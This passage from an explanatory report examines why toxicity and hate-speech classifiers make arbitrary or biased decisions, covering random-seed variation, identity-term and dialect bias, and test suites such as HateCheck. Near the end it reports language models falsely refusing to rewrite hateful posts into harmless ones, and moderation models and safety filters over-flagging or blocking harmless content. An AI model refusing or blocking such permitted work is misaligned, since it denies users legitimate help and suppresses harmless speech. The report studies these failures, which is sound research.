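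In the structural version, the classifier loses 5 points of held-out accuracy when it stops using identity terms, so a developer who judges it by that score will think the correction has made it worse. In the underspecified version, the same correction doesn't lower held-out accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found preliminary support for this in a system that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. Some versions of the model depended on the time of day at which staff had ordered tests, but a model trained without the time stamps did equally well on held-out patients.

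Retraining can help show whether a model's fault comes from the data or from underspecification. If identically trained models have different faults, the data did not determine those faults, which is good evidence of underspecification. A fault they all share is only weak evidence against it, because training can favor the same rule every time. For example, when the weights start at zero and x_B is 2, every run returns rule B, although rule A fits the data just as well. Simplicity bias could have the same effect in a large network.

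### Retraining the same model with different seeds

D'Amour and colleagues tested for such variation by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They first confirmed that the models did about equally well on held-out data, then gave them a stress test, an evaluation designed to show which rule a model follows.

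Their language experiments used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that many later text classifiers build on. Developers first train BERT to fill in missing words in a large collection of text (pretraining) and then train it further on labelled examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five copies with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which gave them 100 models for each task.

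One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models did well, with correlations of between 0.87 and 0.90 with people's ratings. The stress test paired sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". A model that makes no link between gender and occupation should give both pairs the same rating. The researchers measured the correlation between the difference in ratings and the actual share of women in each occupation. It ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

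In a second task, the models had to work out which person a pronoun referred to. Accuracy was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with the share of women in an occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Changing the seed thus made about as much difference as changing the model type, since earlier research had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across entirely different kinds of models.

Across the 100 models, held-out performance was a poor guide to how much a model relied on gender stereotypes. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. These low correlations show that a model could be accurate without relying strongly on gender, which would not be possible in a purely structural failure.

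The pretraining seed also mattered, especially for pronouns, where models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy tended to resemble one another. A site that fine-tunes a public model inherits whatever that copy happened to learn. On a separate test of social stereotypes, the five pretrained copies differed by 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public ranking, even though those six differed in size, design and training data.

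In a third task, models judged whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one of the standard test sets, but their results varied much more on stress tests where misleading patterns in the training data no longer held, such as the tendency of sentences that share many words to follow from each other. Performance on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of performance on another, so a classifier that passes a test for one unintended signal may still depend on another.

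The other experiments had similar results, though the evidence varied in strength. Fifty image classifiers had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from their training data than on the standard test. Ten models for skin conditions seemed to vary by skin type, but for most skin types small samples could explain the variation. The researchers called that analysis exploratory.

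Fine-tuning a pretrained language model was also the standard way to build toxicity classifiers by 2020. So although none of these tasks is harassment detection, there was good reason to expect toxicity classifiers to have the same problem.

### Arbitrary decisions about toxic comments

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether the random seed affects which rule training selects. They compared popular toxicity classifiers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and chose the one that did best on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit insults to social groups. They then fine-tuned its underlying language model, a relative of BERT, 40 times on 4,601 ToxiGen examples, changing only the seed.

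To decide which of the 40 were good enough to compare, they used a Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is close to that of a chosen reference model. The name comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. If h_ref is the reference model and Err is the error rate on the training data, a model h belongs to the set when

Err(h) ≤ (1 + ε) Err(h_ref)

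The reference classifier, from Hugging Face, had a training error of 4.0%. With the tolerance ε set to 0.016, a model could be wrong on up to about 4.06% of the training examples and still pass, and 35 of the 40 models did. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second classifier and comments from Jigsaw, and kept 16 of 20 models.

They reported two measures. Arbitrariness is the share of comments on which at least two models in the set give opposite answers. Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of models that give opposite answers, averaged over all comments. If k of M models flag a comment, the pairwise disagreement on that comment is

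2k(M − k) / (M(M − 1))

Across four datasets, the 35 models had an arbitrariness of 34.2% and an average pairwise disagreement of 8.3%. For the 16 Jigsaw models, the figures were 23.9% and 6.9%.

The two measures differ so much because most conflicts were lopsided. On comments where the 35 models conflicted at all, the average pairwise disagreement was 8.3 / 34.2, or about 24%, which is roughly what results when 5 models disagree with the other 30. Gomez and colleagues compare the models to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, but a fair coin would produce about 50% pairwise disagreement on those comments. Replacing one of these classifiers with another would change about 8% of the decisions on average, not 34%.

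### The number of models and their accuracy

Arbitrariness also depends on how many models the researchers train. An additional model can create a new conflict, but it can't remove one. Suppose that 2% of all possible retrainings would flag a certain comment. The probability that at least two of M models disagree about it is

1 − 0.02ᴹ − 0.98ᴹ

If each model independently has a 2% chance of flipping its decision on a comment, the chance that the models don't all agree is about 4% for two models, 28% for 16, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. The expected pairwise disagreement stays at 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 4%, for any number of models. The arbitrariness of 34.2% for 35 models therefore can't be compared directly with the 23.9% for 16 models, and both figures would probably be higher with 1,000 retrainings. Pairwise disagreement is the better measure for comparing pipelines, while arbitrariness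 measures how many comments could have received a different decision from some model in the sample.

Many of the comments also came from datasets on which the models did badly. The researchers had trained and selected the 35 models on only one of the four datasets. The table compares the reference model's accuracy on each dataset with the accuracy of always choosing the more common label, which is calculated from the dataset's share of toxic comments.

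| Dataset | Reference model's accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common label | Arbitrariness | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 57.5% | 28.6% | 6.8% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 56.3% | 34.1% | 8.4% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 53.2% | 34.4% | 8.7% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 59.4% | 31.9% | 8.4% |

On DynaHate, a dataset of examples written to fool classifiers, the reference model was barely better than a program that never flagged anything. Conflicts between models that can't do a task are less worrying than conflicts between models that can, because a careful site would not deploy models that can't. The ToxiGen figures are a fairer guide because the models were reasonably accurate there. Even so, the models were not quite equally good, with test accuracy ranging from 83.4% to 86.8%.

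The low accuracy also shows that arbitrariness was not the models' main problem on the outside datasets. If the retrained models were about as accurate as the reference model on DynaHate, each was wrong on about 42% of the comments. Two models that disagreed on 8.4% of comments must then both have been wrong on about 38%. A model retrained with a different seed would therefore have repeated roughly nine in ten of another model's errors. On ToxiGen, where the average error rate was 15%, it would have repeated about 77%.

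Gomez and colleagues also asked whether the models conflicted only on sentences that people disagreed about. They used two datasets that record each annotator's judgement and called a sentence clear if no annotator had dissented. The models conflicted more often on unclear sentences, although they were not trained on how the annotators' votes divided. But they also conflicted on many clear ones, so disagreement among people does not explain all of the arbitrariness. One dataset includes sentences with a single annotator, which would count as clear by definition. The other, a collection of Wikipedia comments, had at least eight annotators for each comment, so it is a stronger test of unanimity.

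The rate of conflict also varied by subject. Among the models trained on ToxiGen, arbitrariness was about 35% for hostile speech about LGBTQ people and about 30% for misogynist or misandrist speech. Gomez and colleagues consider this discriminatory because some groups receive less predictable protection than others.

Their legal argument is that a restriction on speech should follow from a rule, and a decision that depends on a random seed does not. A site could point out that a deployed classifier treats identical comments identically, unlike a judge who flips a coin, but that does not explain to a commenter why the site used the model that removed the comment when an equally good one would have let it stand. The commenter could not discover the conflict without a second model. An explanation of the decision may not help, because models with nearly identical accuracy can give contradictory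 explanations, according to research that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reviews.

Training several models and taking a majority vote would make decisions more stable, but not necessarily better. If 30 of 35 retrainings learned rule B in the toy case, the vote would follow rule B and make the same 30 errors every time. Stability can also cause harm when many sites use the same classifier, because a person whose harmless comments it wrongly flags would lose them on every site. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites work suggesting that deliberate, controlled randomness can help with this problem.

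### Evidence from newer models

Researchers rarely repeat such experiments on large language models, because of the cost. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes 1,500 retrained models for medical images, 50 for each combination of dataset and design. By contrast, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of biases in language models, compared three seeds and noted that comparing even that many was unusual.

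The available results follow the earlier pattern, in which averages are steadier than details. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) examined fine-tuned language models on standard language benchmarks and found significant variability both in overall scores and in the answers to individual questions. It gives the example of two models that are each 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their answers. This is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy on a yes-or-no task, so it shows how much the answers of equally accurate models can differ. A typical pair would agree far more often.

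For systems that filter unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies, whether the random seed appears to matter depends on what developers measure. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a filter's F1 scores generally varied little over three seeds. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a fine-tuned safety classifier had to catch enough unsafe material without blocking too much harmless material. On one test set, four of five seeds produced a model that blocked too much, and the fifth produced a model that passed. A developer who trained only once could have concluded either that the pipeline worked or that it failed. F1 does not count the harmless items that a filter correctly lets through, so a stable F1 would not guarantee a stable rate of wrongful blocking.

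*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, reports that choosing the model with the best held-out score would have selected the system that did worst on data from other sources. Small leads between competing classifiers also deserve less trust than they usually get. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations based on medical imaging to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another.

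Sources of randomness in training differ in how much they spread the models' accuracy. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that random starting weights often spread it most widely, so fewer models fell within a fixed tolerance of the best and the Rashomon set, which contains those models, was smaller. Changing the order of the examples, or randomly switching off parts of the network during training, kept accuracies closer together and produced larger sets. On easy image tasks, nearly every model was in the set even with a small tolerance. Varying only one source of randomness may therefore miss part of the range of models that a pipeline can produce.

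A site that buys access to a finished language model can't retrain it, but it still has to choose among products with similar scores. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current models on a standard set of hateful and harmless statements. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on the two kinds, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. The test included 325 hateful statements that appear in seven versions, identical except for the group they attack. DeepSeek Flash, which had the highest balanced accuracy, changed its verdict between versions for 6.2% of these statements. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which had the lowest, did so for 0.9%, and Hy4 Preview did so for 10.5%. Because these are separate products, not retrainings of one model, the differences could come from their data or design as well as from chance. But a site that chose by balanced accuracy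 alone would have passed over the model whose verdicts depended least on which group a statement attacked.

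## The unintended signals that harassment classifiers learn

Like the toy rule, real classifiers have learned to treat mentions of social groups as evidence of abuse. They have also learned to treat football, a dialect and perhaps one writer's habits this way. Such unintended signals predict the labels but aren't part of the concept, and they can enter the training data in two ways. Annotators may wrongly label harmless comments as abusive because the signal is present, or the labels may all be correct but the collection may contain too few harmless comments with the signal. Garg and colleagues call these annotation bias and sampling bias, and say both lead classifiers to rely too much on particular words. Developers need to know which bias they have, because relabelling won't fix sampling bias, and collecting more comments won't fix annotation bias if the same annotators mislabel those too.

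### Identity terms

Early versions of Jigsaw's toxicity classifier gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score, according to Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. The classifier had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments from this source were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the probability that a comment containing the word was toxic:

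P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A program with no other information about a comment would therefore do best to flag it. Jigsaw's models could take the surrounding words into account, but Dixon and colleagues explain that the data contained too few harmless uses of such terms for the models to learn to do so. The imbalance varied by term. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall and "Muslim" twice as common, while "feminist" was equally common in both.

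Dixon and colleagues attribute the fault to this imbalance. They reduced the fault by adding harmless text that contained the terms, without changing any labels, which is good evidence that the labels were sound and the problem was in which text had been collected.

An ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. Of the 31,866 held-out comments, about 160 would have contained "gay", and about 68 of those would have been harmless. Even if the classifier had flagged all 68, its accuracy would have dropped by only 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers instead put identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything", the false positive rate varied widely between terms.

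How a site uses the scores determines whom these errors harm. If it deletes high-scoring comments, gay people find it harder to talk about their lives. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a site reviews every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments with the word "gay" might appear sooner, and everyone else would have to wait.

### Gender words

*Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Park, Shin and Fung, 2018) describes a similar error, in which a classifier judged "You are a good woman" to be sexist. The classifier had been trained on about 18,000 tweets, a third of them sexist. The people who collected the tweets had searched for terms such as "feminazi", which brought in many attacks on women and few ordinary remarks about them.

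To measure the effect, Park and colleagues wrote 576 pairs of sentences that differed only in a gender word. They trained three kinds of neural network, each with three different sets of starting word representations. The networks wrongly flagged harmless sentences about women 14 to 37 percentage points more often than the matching sentences about men. They also missed more of the abusive sentences about men. The gap in false positives was wider when the networks started from word representations learned from news articles or Wikipedia, so part of the signal came from outside the labelled tweets.

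The networks' ROC AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on held-out tweets, but only between 0.54 and 0.66 on the paired sentences (0.5 is chance). Gender words explain only part of this drop, because the networks had learned to detect sexism, while the paired sentences counted as abusive if they contained any insult. For example, "You are a disgusting man" is rude without being clearly sexist. But "You are a good woman" is harmless by either standard, so this difference would not explain a network flagging it as abusive.

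Experts had labelled the sexist tweets, and Park and colleagues attribute the gap in false positives to a lack of harmless examples about women, not to the labels. When they trained the same networks on 60,000 tweets from a collection that began with a random sample, the gap was below 5 points. The larger collection also covered a broader category, abuse in general, so the sampling method may not explain all of the improvement.

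### Topics and authors

The collection that supplied these sexist tweets had a more surprising fault. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for the words most strongly associated with abuse in it. They ranked each word w by its pointwise mutual information with the abusive label:

PMI(w, abuse) = log [P(abuse | w) / P(abuse)]

The value is zero when a word doesn't help predict the label, and it rises as the word becomes concentrated in abusive posts. In a Twitter dataset that began with a random sample, the ten words with the highest values were all swear words, slurs or insults. The top four in the dataset discussed here were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the tweets argued about whether women should commentate on football.

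Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the collection and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 350 of them (70%) as abusive. No more than 25 of the 500 (5%) were abusive, so at least 325 of the flags were wrong.

The labels were sound here too, since the tweets about commentators often were sexist. But Wiegand and colleagues also found that removing 25 topic words, along with both their harmless and abusive contexts, lowered the classifier's F1 on held-out tweets from 80.5 to 74.7. A developer choosing between the two versions by held-out score would therefore have kept the one that flags football fans. This fault is a structural failure, because the topic words did help to predict the labels in this collection.

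Other narrow collections had their own signals. In one, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the most predictive words because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In another, from Facebook, common Arabic first names such as Nahid were strongly associated with abuse.

A few accounts also posted most of the abuse in the football collection. One posted 99% of the racist tweets, and two posted more than 70% of the sexist ones. A random split puts tweets by the same account in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can score well by recognising that account's usual subjects and phrasing. Two other research teams reported good results from classifiers that used information about each tweet's author, but they tested only on this collection.

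Wiegand and colleagues counted the authors but did not measure how much a classifier that reads only the text relies on their habits. If it does rely on them, it can wrongly flag people who write about the same subjects and fail to protect the targets of racists who write differently. Correct labels can't prevent this, because the data lacks racist abuse by other people.

### African American English

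African American English is a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and applied them to tweets by people whose language resembled that of either Black or white neighbourhoods, according to a model built from census data and tweet locations. One classifier marked 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. A harassment classifier flagged 3.2% and 2.3%. The rate was significantly higher for white-aligned tweets only for racism in one dataset, where both rates were below 0.5%.

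Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the rates don't show how many flags were wrong. The Black-aligned tweets may have contained more words that met the datasets' definitions. For example, Davidson and colleagues found a form of a racial slur that many Black speakers use among themselves in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The figures for a common sexist insult were 1.7% and 0.5%. But even if the first classifier had flagged every tweet with either word, the two words would explain at most about 3.5 points of the 10.8-point gap. When the researchers compared only tweets that shared one of these words, the differences usually shrank but persisted.

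*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) compared classifiers' predictions with annotators' labels. In one dataset, annotators had labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among the tweets they had not labelled offensive, the classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible because annotators had labelled almost all of the African American English tweets offensive. The classifier was wrong about only 5.7% of the tweets in that group, so at most 5.7 / 46.3, or about 12%, can have had any other label.

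Evidence supports two explanations for such a lopsided collection. One is that annotators misjudge the dialect. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets and told some of them which dialect a tweet was probably in. Without this information, workers said "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The share fell to 33.1% among workers told the likely dialect, and to 30.1% among those asked to consider the author's likely race. The text was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the annotators. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Annotators' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American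 English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

The other explanation is sampling. The dataset's creators searched for terms from a list of hate speech, so the tweets they found in the dialect would mostly have contained one of those terms. The 46.3% error rate supports this explanation because annotators had not called those tweets offensive, so the classifier was not just copying their labels. It had seen few tweets in the dialect labelled inoffensive, although mislabelling would also have made these scarcer. Subject matter may contribute too. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) identified two topics that were especially common in abusive tweets, one of which was strongly associated with African American English.

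The size of the effect is uncertain because both research teams inferred dialect from vocabulary, so a swear word common in the dialect could raise both a tweet's dialect score and its offensiveness score. Sap and colleagues also used tweets by people who had stated their own race. With those tweets, the classifier was 1.5 times as likely to call a tweet offensive if its author was Black, a smaller gap than the more than twofold difference they found using inferred dialect.

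To fix this problem, a developer would probably need both annotators who know the dialect and many more ordinary tweets written in it. Until the problem is fixed, Black users are more likely to lose harmless messages, including messages to one another.

### Swear words and reclaimed slurs

Swearing is a special case because it is an unintended signal only for some constructs. A site that forbids bad language can reasonably use swear words as evidence, but they are an unreliable guide to harassment because people often swear without harassing anyone.

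Datasets strengthen the link between offensive words and the harassment label in two ways. Their creators often find comments by searching for offensive words, and annotators who have to decide whether a comment is "rude" may say yes to a friendly obscenity. A classifier can then predict the label from little more than the word. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although the two sentences mean the same thing in African American English. Annotators who correctly apply a rule against rudeness still produce labels that are wrong for harassment, so the developer has to change the construct being labeled and collect new labels.

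Reclaimed slurs are hard to classify because the right label depends on who is speaking. Members of a group sometimes adopt a word that others have used against them, such as "queer", but the word remains offensive when outsiders use it. A classifier given only the text will therefore let some slurs through or block some acceptable posts by members of the group, however good its training data.

### Quotation and counterspeech

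People who report or challenge abuse often quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) relates the errors classifiers make as a result to the philosophical distinction between using words and mentioning them. A moderator who writes "I deleted the comment that said women are dumb" mentions an insult without using it.

In a classifier that adds up a weight for each word, "women are dumb" contributes the same amount to the score whether or not it is quoted. In the sentence "I deleted the comment 'women are dumb'", the first four words could offset that amount only if training had given them strongly negative weights, which is unlikely when quotations are rare in the data. More complex models can represent how the two parts of the sentence relate, but they also need training examples in which doing so improves their predictions.

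*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (Jin, Wanner and Koya, 2024) found that hate speech classifiers confused hatred with negative emotion in general. The paper used GPT-4 to identify the emotions in 4,438 test messages. The classifiers performed worst on messages that expressed annoyance, disapproval, sadness or fear, and tended to flag harmless ones, including posts by people who were sad about hate speech or objected to it. Most hateful messages in the test expressed disgust, disapproval, anger or fear, so a classifier that had learned to detect those emotions would catch most of the hateful messages but also flag many that criticize them.

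The test messages had clear labels, so these were the classifiers' mistakes. But training labels can contain the same mistake, as they did when Yu and colleagues' annotators judged replies without the parent comment. A developer whose annotators worked without context would need to have them relabel the replies with the parent comments before collecting more.

### Hostility without the usual words

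A classifier that relies on these signals will also miss abuse that lacks them. Wiegand and colleagues call abuse explicit if it contains an abusive word and implicit if it relies on other means, such as sarcasm or stereotypes. One of their examples is a man's remark that he has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman. They used a list of abusive words to estimate how much of the abuse in six datasets was explicit, then trained the same kind of classifier on each dataset.

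| Dataset and source | Explicit share of the abuse | F1 on the same dataset | Average F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (Wikipedia) | 76.9% | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta (Twitter) | 75.9% | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi (various) | 64.7% | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner (various) | 51.3% | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem (Twitter) | 44.4% | 80.5 | 58.4 |
| Kumar (Facebook) | 32.7% | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Classifiers tested on the dataset they were trained on generally score lower when less of the abuse in it is explicit. The exception is the football collection, listed under Waseem, where the classifier scored 80.5 even though most of the abuse was implicit. Its average F1 dropped by 22 points on the other datasets, much as one would expect if it had been detecting talk about football rather than subtle sexism. Differences in what the datasets are meant to measure probably account for some of the drop.

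The Kaggle, Founta and Razavi datasets began with random samples, so their higher share of explicit abuse may reflect what people post. Wiegand and colleagues suggest that annotators may instead notice explicit abuse more readily. If so, annotators have labeled some implicit abuse "harmless", and classifiers trained on those labels learn to let it through. A later position paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, reports that classifiers still did not detect such abuse well and argues that the design of existing datasets makes it difficult to learn.

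Identity terms affect this error too. Jin and colleagues inserted each of seven target groups into 333 sentence templates. Every classifier they tested scored sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims as more hateful than the same sentences about women and disabled people. They then measured each classifier's recall on more realistic hateful messages written by a language model.

| Target of the hateful message | Perspective ("identity attack" score) | ToxDect | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
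|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Muslims | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gay people | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Trans people | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Immigrants | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Disabled people | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.93 |

Perspective missed 45% of the hateful messages about disabled people but only 3% of those about Black people. However, 16% of its flags on messages about Black people were wrong, compared with 2% for women. The same signal can therefore expose one group to more abuse and another to more censorship. ToxDect had the widest differences between groups, although its developers designed it to reduce bias towards particular words and dialects. Jin and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too few examples about the groups it performed badly on, which would again be a sampling fault.

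### What has changed with language models

Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe content, did better than the older classifiers in this 2024 test. Its 8-billion-parameter version also had less identity bias than its 1-billion-parameter version. Wang and Song's 2026 test of four models suggests that the signal has weakened further in some products but persists in others.

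*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that language models still wrongly flag harmless comments more often when the comments contain profanity, slurs or insults. But the models also flagged a substantial number of harmless comments with no offensive words, and some topics were more closely associated with these errors than others. Sensitive subjects have therefore partly replaced offensive words as the unintended signal.

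Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) conjectured in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that toxicity classifiers might react to indirect references to a group as well as to its name. One of their examples is a comment about whether headscarves are a religious requirement or a cultural choice. A model with broad knowledge of the world can associate headscarves with Islam, and Islam with the hostility that often surrounds it online, even if the comment is calm. Deleting the word "Muslim" would not remove that association.

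Other signals are unrelated to social groups. For example, Yue documented in 2026 that Claude Haiku 5.5 tends to flag harmless news comments that repeat the word "you". The word is a reasonable clue to a personal attack, since insults usually have a target, but people also use it to ask questions and give advice.

Language models can also refuse to work with hateful text, even when the user is trying to make it less hateful. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detoxification*, asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in a harmless form. The models refused disproportionately often when a post attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. Translating English posts into Chinese before the rewriting, and back afterwards, substantially reduced refusals and kept the content, so the refusals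 must have depended partly on the language of the request. This is only indirect evidence about moderation, because refusing a task is different from classifying a comment.

A language model's signals are also harder to trace to their source. Dixon and colleagues could count how often "gay" occurred in their training comments, but a site that uses a commercial language model can't inspect its training text or the judgements used to train it to be cautious. The site can see that the model over-flags a subject but not whether biased labels or missing examples are the cause. The dialect experiments described above all tested older classifiers, so they don't show how current models treat African American English. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that comparatively little research has examined excessive moderation by generative AI systems.

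### Are the correlations real information?

Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, argue that most corrections teach a model to ignore identity terms, although these terms can be essential for recognising an attack on a group. Their model combines the presence of an identity term with an estimate of how subjective the comment is, because hostile comments about groups tend to express opinions. It had a higher F1 than plain BERT on all four datasets they used, by up to 2.43%. Plain BERT had flagged the factual sentence "men and women are segregated in mosques", a mistake that the subjectivity estimate would help to avoid. The estimate would help less with "I love being a Muslim", which is subjective but harmless.

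The objection is right that the correlations exist and that using them can raise accuracy. About 640 of Jigsaw's training comments contained the word "gay", roughly 370 of them toxic and 270 harmless. If a classifier could learn nothing else from those comments, flagging all of them would cause 270 errors and flagging none would cause 370. Using the word would avoid 100 errors, or 0.08% of the whole collection, but it would wrongly flag all 270 harmless comments.

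This advantage depends on two conditions. First, the classifier must lack better evidence, since a model that could interpret the rest of the comment would gain little from the word. Second, new comments must come from a similar mixture. On a support forum where only 5% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, flagging all of them would cause nineteen errors for every one it prevented. The football classifier failed in this way when it was applied to ordinary tweets about sport.

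Even where both conditions hold, a feature's correlation with harassment does not make it part of the concept. One can test whether it is by changing only that feature and checking whether this affects if the sentence is harassment. Replacing "good" with "disgusting" in "You are a good woman" does affect this, but replacing "gay" with "tall" in "I am a gay man" does not, regardless of what other people have written with the word "gay".

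Identity terms sometimes help determine whether a comment is harassment. "They belong in a zoo" is harmless if "they" are penguins and hateful if they are immigrants, so a classifier needs information about the group to distinguish the two. But harassment depends on what a comment says about the group, which a weight attached to the group's name cannot represent.

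## Testing for unintended signals and correcting them

A developer can run "I am a gay man" and "I am a tall man" through a trained classifier and compare the scores. If the first score is much higher, the classifier is using the word "gay" as evidence of abuse. An ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal this because too few comments contain the word, so developers need stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

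A stratified test measures accuracy separately for different parts of the test data. For example, a site could compare the false positive rate for comments that mention Muslims with the rate for all other comments. This requires no new comments, only a record of which groups each comment mentions. However, some of the parts may be small. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) used a test set of 20,000 news comments, of which only 83 were in the group for Jewish people. With so few comments, an error rate of 15% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

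A shifted test uses data from a different source than the training data. Surana trained a small language model on news comments and tested it on social media posts from HateXplain. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.940 to 0.564, little better than chance. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since the news comments were labeled for toxicity and the HateXplain posts for hate speech.

A contrastive test uses matched pairs that differ in one respect. The right answer may stay the same across a pair, as with the gay man and the tall man, or change, as with "Nobody wants you here" and "Everybody wants you here". These tests give the clearest evidence of what a classifier is reacting to, but someone has to write the pairs and decide the right answers.

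### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a large set of such tests for hate speech. They borrowed the idea of functional testing from software engineering, where testers check a program's outputs against its specification without examining its code. Drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, they listed 59 abilities a classifier might need and wrote tests for 29 of them. Eighteen tests contain hateful statements, such as threats and misspelt insults, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble hateful ones.

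Most of the test sentences come from templates, such as "I hate" followed by the name of one of seven groups. Five annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

In December 2020 and January 2021, they tested two commercial filters, Perspective (using its "identity attack" score) and SiftNinja, along with two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets. The table gives the share of sentences that each classified correctly.

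| Type of sentence | BERT (Davidson tweets) | BERT (Founta tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 87.2% | 75.9% | 100.0% | 4.5% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Neutral mentions of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| All hateful sentences | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
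| All harmless sentences | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Perspective caught every direct threat but also flagged 96% of the sentences that negated hate, which is consistent with it reacting to hostile words near a group's name. SiftNinja did well on harmless sentences only because it flagged so few sentences overall, and it caught just 9% of the hateful ones. A developer therefore has to look at the results for hateful sentences and their harmless counterparts together.

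The two BERT models had almost the same F1 on held-out tweets (70.8 and 70.3, averaged over hateful and harmless tweets), but on template sentences about disabled people, one was 71% accurate and the other 37%. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the held-out scores, though it is not evidence of random variation between training runs, because the models were trained on different data. Over the whole suite, both models were less accurate than a program that flagged everything would have been (68.8%).

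The suite also depends on a particular construct, hate speech, which Röttger and colleagues define as abuse that targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it. The correct label for "I will hurt you" is therefore "non-hateful", and a harassment classifier that passed this test would let a threat through. The researchers also left out sentences that need context and types of statement that people disagree about calling hateful, such as jokes. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the approach to ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of them.

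### Measuring how an identity term shifts the scores

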